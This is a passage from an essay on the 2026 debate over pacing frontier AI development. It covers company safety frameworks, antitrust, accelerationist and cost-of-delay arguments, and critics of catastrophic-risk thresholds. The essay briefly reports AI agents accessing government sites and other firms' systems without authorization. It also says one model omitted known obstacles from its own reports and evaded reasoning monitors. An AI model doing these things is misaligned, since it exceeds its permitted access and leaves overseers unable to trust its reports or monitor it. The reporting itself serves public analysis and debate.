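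In 2023, he had thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He now thought another year or two spent on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the danger. He did not ask anyone to stop training models, and he expected progress would "still seem fast".

His plan had three steps.

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
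- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, China above all.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei called on governments to require other frontier companies to take it too. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators the same access in a reply that Manton Reece quotes in a blog post also called *Pacing the Frontier*.

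David Sacks had left his post as AI czar in March but still advised the president on science and technology. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his reply to the companies. He said they were free to slow down, and that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But he wanted them to stop asking for an antitrust waiver and for an approval process that would override product liability. He thought liability and market pressure already disciplined them, and he doubted that METR was independent. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

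Sacks accepted transparency and audit standards as long as the auditors had no ties to any AI company, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report of his Bloomberg interview on 14 September. He objected to companies treating the safety of their own products as something to bargain with.

Sacks did not object in principle to a company slowing itself down, though he thought the fears behind it were exaggerated. This position is close to Thierer's doctrine. Sacks and Amodei also agreed on the need for outside audits, which is easy to miss in the dispute about cartels.

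Some people who want much stricter control of AI companies agreed with parts of Sacks's reply. Sacks endorsed a post by Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, arguing that AI companies should answer in court for unsafe products. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also cites Khan and shares the doubts about METR. He points out that the bank supervisors Amodei cited as a precedent are there because the government requires them. He thinks evaluators who sit among Anthropic's staff on a fraction of their pay will eventually apply for jobs there. Sacks concludes that no approval regime should be built on such evaluators, while Karpf concludes that only government enforcement can make them effective.

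The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column that its author says was mostly written by Anthropic's Claude, criticized the September essay for not mentioning product liability. Amodei addressed the subject in his second essay, at the end of November, where he proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and pacing frontier development generally.

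*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei wanted these rules "in addition to" product liability. Under his proposal, complying with them would not protect a company from being sued, and states could generally pass stricter laws. That answers Sacks's complaint about overriding liability, but not his opposition to an approval process.

Amodei would still make a company pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care. According to Constantin, the European Union will go further from 9 December by treating standalone software as a product under strict liability. An injured person will then have to show that the software was defective, but not that its maker was careless. Critics who want liability to replace regulation have to say which standard they mean. Under Amodei's, a court would have to decide what reasonable care is for a frontier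 model, and the companies' own frameworks would be an obvious place to look.

### Whether one company can hold back alone

The usual answer to "go ahead and slow down" is that whoever does it falls behind competitors. The employees who signed the July letter on pacing described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", a phrase Vanderpool quotes in a Substack note.

In a simple game that illustrates the problem, two companies each choose to slow down or to race. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so both race and get 2, although both would have gotten 3 by slowing down.

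Real-world payoffs may be different. A company that sincerely expected a catastrophe from racing wouldn't value winning the race at 4. This partly supports Sacks's suggestion that worried companies should stop. But if its rival will race regardless, stopping may not prevent the catastrophe.

Caution may also bring commercial advantages. Amodei relies on a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract staff and other companies copy them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies soon take an interest in the practice. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, and he thinks the standards it is setting are far too low. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues for pacing from the accelerationist side, with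 the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

Companies can evidently hold back for a few weeks. Parekh (2026) reports in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Investors did not seem alarmed, as its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

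Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, much longer than Anthropic's voluntary 14. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, as he says, that wait could use up much of a company's lead. This would explain why he wants every company to accept it at the same time, although he hasn't shown that a longer wait would ruin Anthropic.

Companies could escape the game with a binding agreement, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would make the consumers' paid subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's statement that coordinating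 on pace would need a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

Companies publicly supporting the same idea on the same day doesn't prove that they had an agreement, but the antitrust worry is reasonable. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that cheap engineering endangered the public. The court did not accept public safety as a defence for suppressing competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) nevertheless calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

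Sacks's advice has a gap because he told the companies to agree not to build superintelligence but opposed the waiver that might make such an agreement lawful. Each company can still slow down separately, for as long as it can sustain the slowdown. The government could also set one minimum standard for every company, which would need no private agreement, but Thierer's objections to rules imposed in advance would apply in full.

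## The moral case for speed and the delays so far

A company can be wrong to hold back its own model even if it is free to do so. Jezos and bayeslord think holding back is wrong because, on their reading of physics, the universe favours faster growth. Andreessen thinks it is wrong because people die while they wait for better AI. His argument is much stronger, and we can test it with rough numbers.

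### The appeal to thermodynamics

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from dissipative adaptation, a hypothesis of the physicist Jeremy England. According to this hypothesis, when energy flows through matter for long enough, the matter tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing energy and giving it off as heat. Jezos and bayeslord take this to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder).

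1. Life is one of these arrangements, because organisms take in energy and copy themselves.
2. Intelligence does the same thing faster, by letting organisms find new resources within a lifetime.
3. Companies and states compete for resources as organisms do, and capitalism directs resources to the ones that are useful to civilization.
4. People should therefore help the process along, following the "will of the universe", and not try to slow it.

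The word "exponentially" comes from a real result. In its simplest form, a process that produces an amount S of entropy, in suitable units, is e^S times as likely as its exact reverse. If S is 10, that is about 22,000 times. This is why eggs break and don't reassemble. But the result only compares a process with its own reverse, so it doesn't rank one civilization above another. It also doesn't show that faster is better. A forest fire turns stored energy into heat much faster than the living forest would have, and few people would call that progress. Even a supporter's essay, Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, concedes that explaining life and consciousness will probably take new physics.

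Even if the physics were right, step 4 wouldn't follow, because a tendency in nature doesn't show that its result is good. David Hume made the general point in 1740 that facts alone can't establish what ought to be, and that the argument also needs a premise about value. One reader, commenting under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her nutrients back in the ecosystem.

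Jezos and bayeslord could respond in two ways. They could say that resistance is pointless because more intelligent civilizations will win in any case. But then a cautious AI company does no harm either, and there is little need for an accelerationist movement. Or they could add the missing premise that growth and intelligence are good. Many people would agree, mostly because growth has made human beings healthier and richer. The argument would then rest on human welfare rather than thermodynamics.

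Their case can't rest entirely on human welfare, though. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, and they expect minds to move into machines in order to spread beyond Earth. A future in which machines had replaced humanity might count as a success. They tell readers not to worry that those machines might lack consciousness, because unconscious minds would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but they offer no evidence for this.

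Their argument from variety is better. They cite Fisher's theorem in genetics, by which natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members differ more in fitness. By analogy, an industry should adapt faster if its companies try different things than if they all follow one plan. This is a decent reason to want several AI developers, and perhaps several kinds of safety framework. But selection works only if the rest survive when some fail. If each of 50 developers independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that nobody survived, the combined chance would be about 39%, and adding developers would raise it.

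### Andreessen's argument about lives

In the passage of his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that TechRadar reproduces, Andreessen lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI can fix. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder".

If AI will prevent deaths, then delaying it plausibly means that some people die who would have lived. Calling the delay murder requires a further argument, because most people distinguish killing someone from failing to save them. Anyone who rejects that distinction has to reject it in every case. An investor who funds a photo-sharing app instead of a cancer laboratory would then be a murderer, and so would anyone who sped up AI and thereby caused a catastrophe. Fortune (2023) raised a similar point by asking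 about the lives that AI might end.

Fortune also asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. That reply was fair in 2023 but is weaker now, because the models that companies have paused are general-purpose ones that scientists use. OpenAI has put 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

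The number of lives lost to a delay depends on what a company delays. Pausing a language model does little to delay crash-avoidance systems in cars. OpenAI offers a separate life-sciences model, Rosalind, to biologists it has vetted, whose requests a filter might otherwise block. A delay could either increase or reduce deaths from pandemics, because an AI system that helps design vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen.

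### What a month's delay costs

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, or 6 million a year. A month's delay would then result in 500,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. Anyone who proposes the delay owes an explanation for a loss of that size.

Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Dividing 500,000 by 8 billion gives 0.0000625, so a month's delay would save as many lives as it loses if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.00625 percentage points, or 1 in 16,000. Lowering the chance from 5% to 4.99% would save 800,000 lives on average, which is more than the 500,000 lost, so the delay would be worth it.

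| Assumptions | Lives lost to the delay | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One month, 6 million deaths prevented a year | 500,000 | 0.00625 percentage points (1 in 16,000) |
| The delay lasts a year | 6 million | 0.075 points (1 in 1,300) |
| AI would prevent all 60 million deaths a year | 5 million | 0.0625 points (1 in 1,600) |
| The catastrophe is a pandemic that kills 20 million | 500,000 | 2.5 points (1 in 40) |
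| Extinction also costs 100 future lives for each person now alive | 500,000 | 0.0000625 points (1 in 1.6 million) |

Defenders of the frameworks should worry most about the pandemic row. Many of the dangers the frameworks name would fall far short of extinction, and preventing them through a general delay would mean giving up a lot. A filter or a restricted release would mean giving up much less, so it could be justified even if it prevented much less harm.

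Nobody can measure a change of 0.00625 percentage points in the chance of extinction, so the calculation can't be used to judge whether a particular month of delay was worthwhile. It does show that the disagreement is over how much safety a delay adds. If a delay adds none, whatever is lost by waiting is lost for nothing, however large the danger. And if the delay lets a careless company overtake a careful one, it might increase the danger.

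### Future people, old age and growth

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even when counting everyone who might ever live. He conservatively estimated that each second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies forfeits a hundred trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years wastes at most about 1% of the time available, while extinction wastes all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would therefore be worth such a delay.

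Bostrom's 2026 paper "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" counts only people who are alive now, and it supports Andreessen's position much more. Everyone alive will die without a very large advance in medicine, so Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, but would have 1,400 if superintelligence let them keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only alternative were never building it, they would gain life expectancy by accepting any risk of catastrophe up to about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

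People can also wait a year instead of choosing between now and never, and about 0.75% of them (60 million out of 8 billion) die in that time. On this view, waiting makes sense as long as each year of safety work reduces the risk by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom thinks safety work may go fastest once developers have the finished system. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best plan was to develop the system quickly and then pause briefly before full use, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A framework under which a company trains a model, tests it and holds the release until its safeguards work is fairly close to that plan, unlike a general moratorium.

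In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept in exchange for growth if AI might raise growth to 10% a year but might also kill everyone. The answer depends on how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer. The simplified version of his calculation below assumes that growth without AI is 2% a year, that people have a 1% chance of dying each year, and that a year of life is worth six times what a person spends in it.

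- If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, a lifetime is worth 800 units without AI and 1,600 with it. People would accept a risk of up to 50%.
- If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the totals are 667 and 691. They would accept only about 3.5%.
- If AI also halves the chance of dying each year, the second case becomes 667 against 1,390, and the acceptable risk jumps to 52%.

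Jones likewise finds that longer lives can justify far more risk than higher incomes can. This supports Andreessen's argument about preventing deaths and weakens the e/acc argument about growth. However, it supports Andreessen only if the medical benefits are real and depend on taking the risk.

### How long companies have held back

The documented holds of 2026 are mostly short, and they have different causes.

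| Hold | Length | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, from April | No date set for general release | Hacking ability, for which Anthropic's framework has no threshold |
| OpenAI stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, in July | Varied from run to run | The Hugging Face incident |
| OpenAI slowed work on Astra, from 7 August | At most five weeks before launch | Framework: possible Critical hacking ability |
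| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release, announced 18 August | Two weeks | The incident and the Astra finding together |
| OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | No end date given in August | The same two causes |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September | 11 days | A second incident |
| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, announced 28 September | 50 days until the report on its successor | Unauthorized behaviour |
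| Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model, from November | At least six weeks | Voluntary decision by management |

The delay in releasing Mythos is the longest and has the least to do with a safety framework. Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to find and fix security flaws before attackers could exploit them.

Astra is the clearest case of a framework causing a delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. The hold lasted no more than five weeks, since Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) referred to the launch of GPT-6 Astra as a past event by 11 September. OpenAI would have needed some of that time for ordinary preparation anyway.

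The August pause is harder to classify because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons, without separating their effects.

An incident rather than a capability threshold prompted OpenAI's September pause, though news reports and OpenAI's later account give different impressions of when it began. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI's later account, which 日本時事新聞 summarises, dates the pause from 20 September, when an agent in training got limited access to the internet.

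OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI had already released a model at the Critical level, so dangerous ability alone can't explain the delay.

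Frameworks therefore account for only part of the delay. A company without one would probably still have stopped work after its models got into another firm's systems, if only to repair its own. Some delays have nothing to do with a developer's caution. The US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Siddiqui reported that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because Astra was using so much computing power.

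The two OpenAI pauses with definite lengths add up to 25 days. If they had delayed every benefit of AI by that long, they would have caused about 410,000 deaths, assuming 6 million deaths per year of delay. They can't have delayed every benefit, because customers kept the models they already had and other companies went on training. If OpenAI were responsible for a third of the benefits, the figure would be about 137,000, and the pauses would have to remove a 1 in 58,000 chance of extinction to save as many lives in expectation.

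Critics would do better to focus on permanent burdens, such as the extra computing that monitoring takes, because the delay they cause keeps growing after a pause would have ended. OpenAI wrote in August that tighter security had also brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". If safeguards made progress 5% slower for ten years, AI would reach the same point about six months late, and just over 3 million lives would be lost on the same assumption. Nobody has shown that the slowdown is as large as 5%, but even a smaller one could easily cause more delay than the pauses.

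### The pace of releases

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before it is released to the public.

The slowdown is hard to see in the release dates. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, GPT-5 followed 29 months later in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra came 13 months after that. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the next Astra model, is dated 17 November, about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release. However, version numbers are partly marketing, and releases might have come faster without the holds. Altman also said in August that the pause would affect later releases, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so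 some of the effect may not have appeared yet.

AI developers also held models back for months before the frameworks existed. In 2019 OpenAI took almost nine months to release the full version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news. It then reported no strong evidence of misuse, which makes the case a good example for anyone who thinks AI companies are too easily alarmed. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 by August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before release. Both holds lasted longer than the one on GPT-6 Astra, a far more dangerous model.

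It is less clear what the recent delays achieved. OpenAI has improved containment, since it has cut frontier training off from the internet and can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, according to the passages of OpenAI's safety report that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The newer model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks level scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. However, these comparisons are with the model OpenAI released in September, not the one it shelved, so they don't show how much the extra fifty days helped.

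## The charge that thresholds assume unproven dangers

Holding back a model is worth the cost only if the danger is real, and many critics think the frameworks guard against imaginary dangers. Pieced together from several writers, their argument goes like this:

1. The people who designed the capability thresholds believe that AI may wipe out humanity.
2. Nobody can test that belief, or the evidence for it is too weak.
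3. The thresholds depend on the belief.
4. The thresholds therefore give nobody a good reason to hold back a model.

Andreessen makes the complaint about testing in "Why AI Will Save the World", a June 2023 essay published by his firm, a16z. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound method for estimating the chance of extinction. Matthew Petti, writing in the libertarian magazine *Reason* in September 2026, traces the fear to an "almost religious belief" that superintelligence will soon supplant humanity. The argument fails mainly at step 3, though there is a good deal of truth in steps 1 and 2.

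### Whether anyone can test the prediction

Andreessen asks what would falsify the hypothesis that AI will kill everyone, and how we know "when we are getting into a danger zone." He complains that the only answer he gets is that he can't prove it won't happen.

He has a point about long-range forecasts, which are hard to test. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, another gives 0.1%, and you trust them equally. If humanity survives the decade, your confidence in the first should fall only from 50% to 47%, because she also thought survival was likely. Extinction would leave nobody to compare the forecasts.

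Andreessen's own prediction is no easier to test. He thinks AI, like a toaster, isn't alive and has no goals, so it can't decide to kill people. But a chess program plays to win without being alive. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) doesn't rely on AI coming to life. Written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as an extinction threat, it argues that AI can far surpass human abilities, that such systems would very likely pursue goals, that the goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal.

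Petti's doubts are more relevant because they concern the steps of that argument. He asks whether AI could outdo people at every kind of task, whether self-improving AI would get out of control, whether something could be smarter than humans and still be fixated on a destructive goal, and whether intelligence alone would be enough to defeat human resistance. If the argument needs four independent assumptions and each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all four hold is about 6%. At 80% each it is 41%, and at 20% each it is 0.16%. Being unsure about every step therefore doesn't justify dismissing the conclusion, but the combined probability depends almost entirely on estimates that nobody can check.

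Andreessen's question about the danger zone is easier to answer, and a capability threshold is an attempt to answer it. Researchers can test the claim that a particular model can help novices make a particular weapon, and may find it false, without waiting ten years.

### Probabilities of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, examine the ways a forecaster could justify a risk estimate to a sceptic. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases of superintelligent AI to count. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have a physical theory and thousands of small impacts to extrapolate from. AI forecasters have neither past cases nor such a theory, so they are left with personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed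 up as numbers".

Published estimates do vary enormously. Those below come from a forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, from surveys that Alexander and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cite, and from individuals quoted in *The Problem* and by Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
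|---|---|---|
| Expert forecasters, 2022 | 0.38% (median) | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 3% (median), with the middle half between 0.25% and 12% | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2022 | 5% (typical answer) | Extinction or something similarly severe from AI |
| The same survey, with a question about control | 10% (typical answer) | The same outcome, through losing control of AI |
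| AI researchers, 2024 | At least 10%, according to more than half | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | 10%, and on another occasion over 50% | Extinction within 20 years; "the existential threat" |
| Scott Alexander, a writer worried about AI | 20% to 33% | Extinction from AI |

The 2022 survey's figure for extinction through loss of control of AI is twice its figure for extinction from AI by any route, which is inconsistent because the second includes the first. The two questions may have gone to different people, but the answers evidently depended a good deal on the wording.

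A forecaster's good track record doesn't establish that their estimates of AI risk are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is identical except that he never forecasts below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with probabilities spread evenly across the whole range, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with a common scoring rule. This overstates the difficulty, because a test using only rare events would need far fewer. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of about 300 one-in-a-million events and none happened, the forecasts would look suspect, since at 1% each there would be a 95% chance of at least one happening. But skill at forecasting floods or coups may not carry over to superintelligence.

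This uncertainty is a good reason not to base a law on a figure such as 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But they don't apply this to companies, and they accept that forecasts "may be helpful to companies and other private decision makers". As one reader objected beneath the essay, the uncertainty also counts against their confidence that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk.

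In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) also finds little empirical evidence for estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, and recommends ways of handling uncertainty that don't require them. A conditional commitment is one way to act without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

### Predictions and conditional commitments

A company can set a threshold without predicting that any model will reach it, because the company is only saying what it will do if a test shows a certain ability. In his Carnegie Endowment essay on if-then commitments, Karnofsky points out that people can agree on such a rule while disagreeing about whether the danger is imminent.

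Even when a commitment is conditional, a company needs some reason to think that the condition might be met and that the response would help. A company that promised to stop work if aliens landed, and paid people to watch the sky, would be wasting their time.

The strength of this charge depends partly on what critics mean by "speculative". In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it might be zero and further research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers thought had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until more measurements settled the matter. On this definition, the fact that a danger is speculative is a reason to test for it, but not yet a reason to hold anything back.

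Narayanan and Kapoor apply the word to catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results. They think a system with that defect would usually fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, the owner would switch it off. The argument is sensible, but it relies on people testing their systems and acting on the results, which is roughly what a framework commits a company to do. It also applies less well to a system that behaves well only during testing. They regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

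### Weapons, hacking and loss of control

The case for a biological threshold doesn't need superintelligence. Karnofsky's threat model, his account of how the harm would come about, has four steps:

- An expert can make some chemical or biological weapons on a fairly modest budget.
- Such an expert might be able to coach a novice from a distance, by answering questions and looking at photographs.
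- Few people have the expertise, and very few of them want to commit mass murder.
- A model that coached as well as an expert would make the expertise available to anyone who could use the model.

Researchers can test the second step before any model is capable enough to be dangerous. Karnofsky describes experiments in which novices attempt relevant tasks with a human expert advising them over Slack, while a control group works without the expert. If the expert made no difference, that would cast serious doubt on the threat model.

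The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s failed. It later made the nerve agent sarin and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The earlier failures suggest that know-how is an obstacle for people who want such weapons. However, some of that know-how is practical laboratory skill, which a chatbot may not be able to teach.

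The leading critics accept that misuse is a danger. Andreessen has "no question" that AI will make it easier for criminals and terrorists to do bad things, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that "the risk of bioweapons is real". They dispute the remedy. Andreessen would rely on existing criminal law and using AI for defence. But he also wants to prevent AI-assisted crimes before they happen, and a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon is one way to do that.

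Narayanan and Kapoor raise the more serious objection that a model often lacks the information to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email might be marketing or part of a fraud, and the model receives only the request to write it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on email filters, software repairs and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials. Their argument is convincing for much of hacking, where attackers and defenders need the same skills.

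Karnofsky accepts that strict enough controls on DNA synthesis and other supplies could make biological weapons infeasible even for people with expert advice. The right level for a biological threshold therefore depends on how well suppliers check their orders, and a company can't work it out from the model alone. Suppliers would need time to improve their checks. In a May 2026 essay for the same institute, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that restricting access to advanced AI might help against cyberattacks in the short run.

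The charge is stronger against the thresholds for automated research and misaligned AI. A company can try to measure how much of its research AI does, but much of the reason to worry about the result is that self-improving AI might escape human control, which is one of the assumptions Petti questions. Some loss of control has already occurred with AI far short of superintelligence, when agents broke into other companies' systems without anyone asking them to, but the claim that AI could cause human extinction goes much further.

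### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's 10 percent

The claim that AI could cause human extinction got most of the attention this autumn. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic (Huamani, 2026). He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*.

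Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Nolan reports that Hubinger personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", a period several years longer than Coxon's wording allowed. Hubinger added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Petti restated the estimate as a 10% chance that Hubinger's own product would cause extinction, although Hubinger had said "AI", not Claude.

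Karnofsky also uses a figure of 10%, but for a different purpose, in an example of a threshold. He imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. A model would cross the threshold if its advice gave this attacker a "substantial chance" ("for instance, greater than 10 percent") of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

If Hubinger lowered his estimate to 0.1%, every model would be as close to that threshold as it is now. A model could cross it even if everyone were sure that humanity would survive. The companies' biological thresholds also concern what a model can or will do for an attacker, and nobody needs a probability of extinction to apply them.

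The resignation supports step 1 of the critics' argument, at least for Anthropic. Karnofsky, who now works at the company, put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 in a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*. But people without his outlook have named the same dangers. A 2023 American executive order listed weapons, hacking and AI that evades human control, and 29 countries signed a declaration expressing particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

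Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people worried about extinction are drawn to forecasting it. This self-selection doesn't make their views false. It is a fair reason to discount an estimate supported only by someone's word, such as Hubinger's 10%, but a poor reason to discount a test that a sceptic could repeat.

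Petti relies on the philosopher Émile Torres, who groups these beliefs under the label TESCREAL, an acronym for seven related philosophies that include transhumanism and effective altruism. If that ancestry discredits the fear of AI, it is a problem for accelerationists too, since Jezos and bayeslord also expect minds to move into machines. Torres (2026) says in *AI Safety, Explained* that there was apparently a coordinated effort to publicise Coxon's resignation. Coxon told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation because he left before any of his equity vested (the vesting date was two months away, according to Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). Neither the publicity effort nor his lack of equity is evidence of whether he is right about AI.

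### Where judgment comes in

A critic can accept all this and still object that a conditional rule hides many unproven judgments. Someone has to choose the dangers, and that choice partly reflects what the designers already feared. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six candidate abilities, and companies have chosen differently. OpenAI, for example, has a threshold for hacking, while Anthropic doesn't. Karnofsky admits that if-then commitments suit a few large catastrophes better than harms that build up from many small incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about these cumulative harms, such as inequality and the concentration of power.

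Deciding where to set a threshold also involves guesswork, because nobody knows how many people would try to make a weapon. If ten people a year tried, and a model raised each one's chance of success from 1% to 10%, successful attacks would go from one a decade to one a year. If only one person a century tried, successful attacks would go from one every 10,000 years to one every 1,000.

Inconclusive tests are the critics' best example. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to completely rule out a dangerous ability, so he suggests leaving a buffer and applying the safeguards when a model seems close. A company that does this will sometimes apply safeguards to a model that lacks the ability. Suppose that 5 of every 100 models have the ability, and that a cautious test flags all 5 but also flags 19 of the other 95. Then 19 of its 24 alarms would be false.

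That might still be a good policy. The company would be paying for safeguards on 24 models to make 5 dangerous ones safer, which is worthwhile if the harm prevented at each dangerous model is at least 4.8 times the cost of safeguarding one model. Someone who expects a pandemic will think this condition is easily met, but someone who expects only a few more failed attempts by amateurs won't. Beliefs about catastrophe therefore affect the frameworks through the size of the buffer, although they aren't part of the threshold's definition. Critics could reasonably ask each company how many false alarms it expects and what test result would persuade it to remove a safeguard.

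## What tests and incidents show about the threat models

Hacking is now better supported by evidence than any other danger the frameworks list. The evidence on biological weapons is mixed, because AI helps novices a great deal on computer tests but has made little measurable difference in the laboratory. This summer's incidents are evidence that companies can lose control of AI systems, but the damage was limited, and the claim that such a loss of control could lead to catastrophe is still mostly conjecture.

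### Novices in the laboratory

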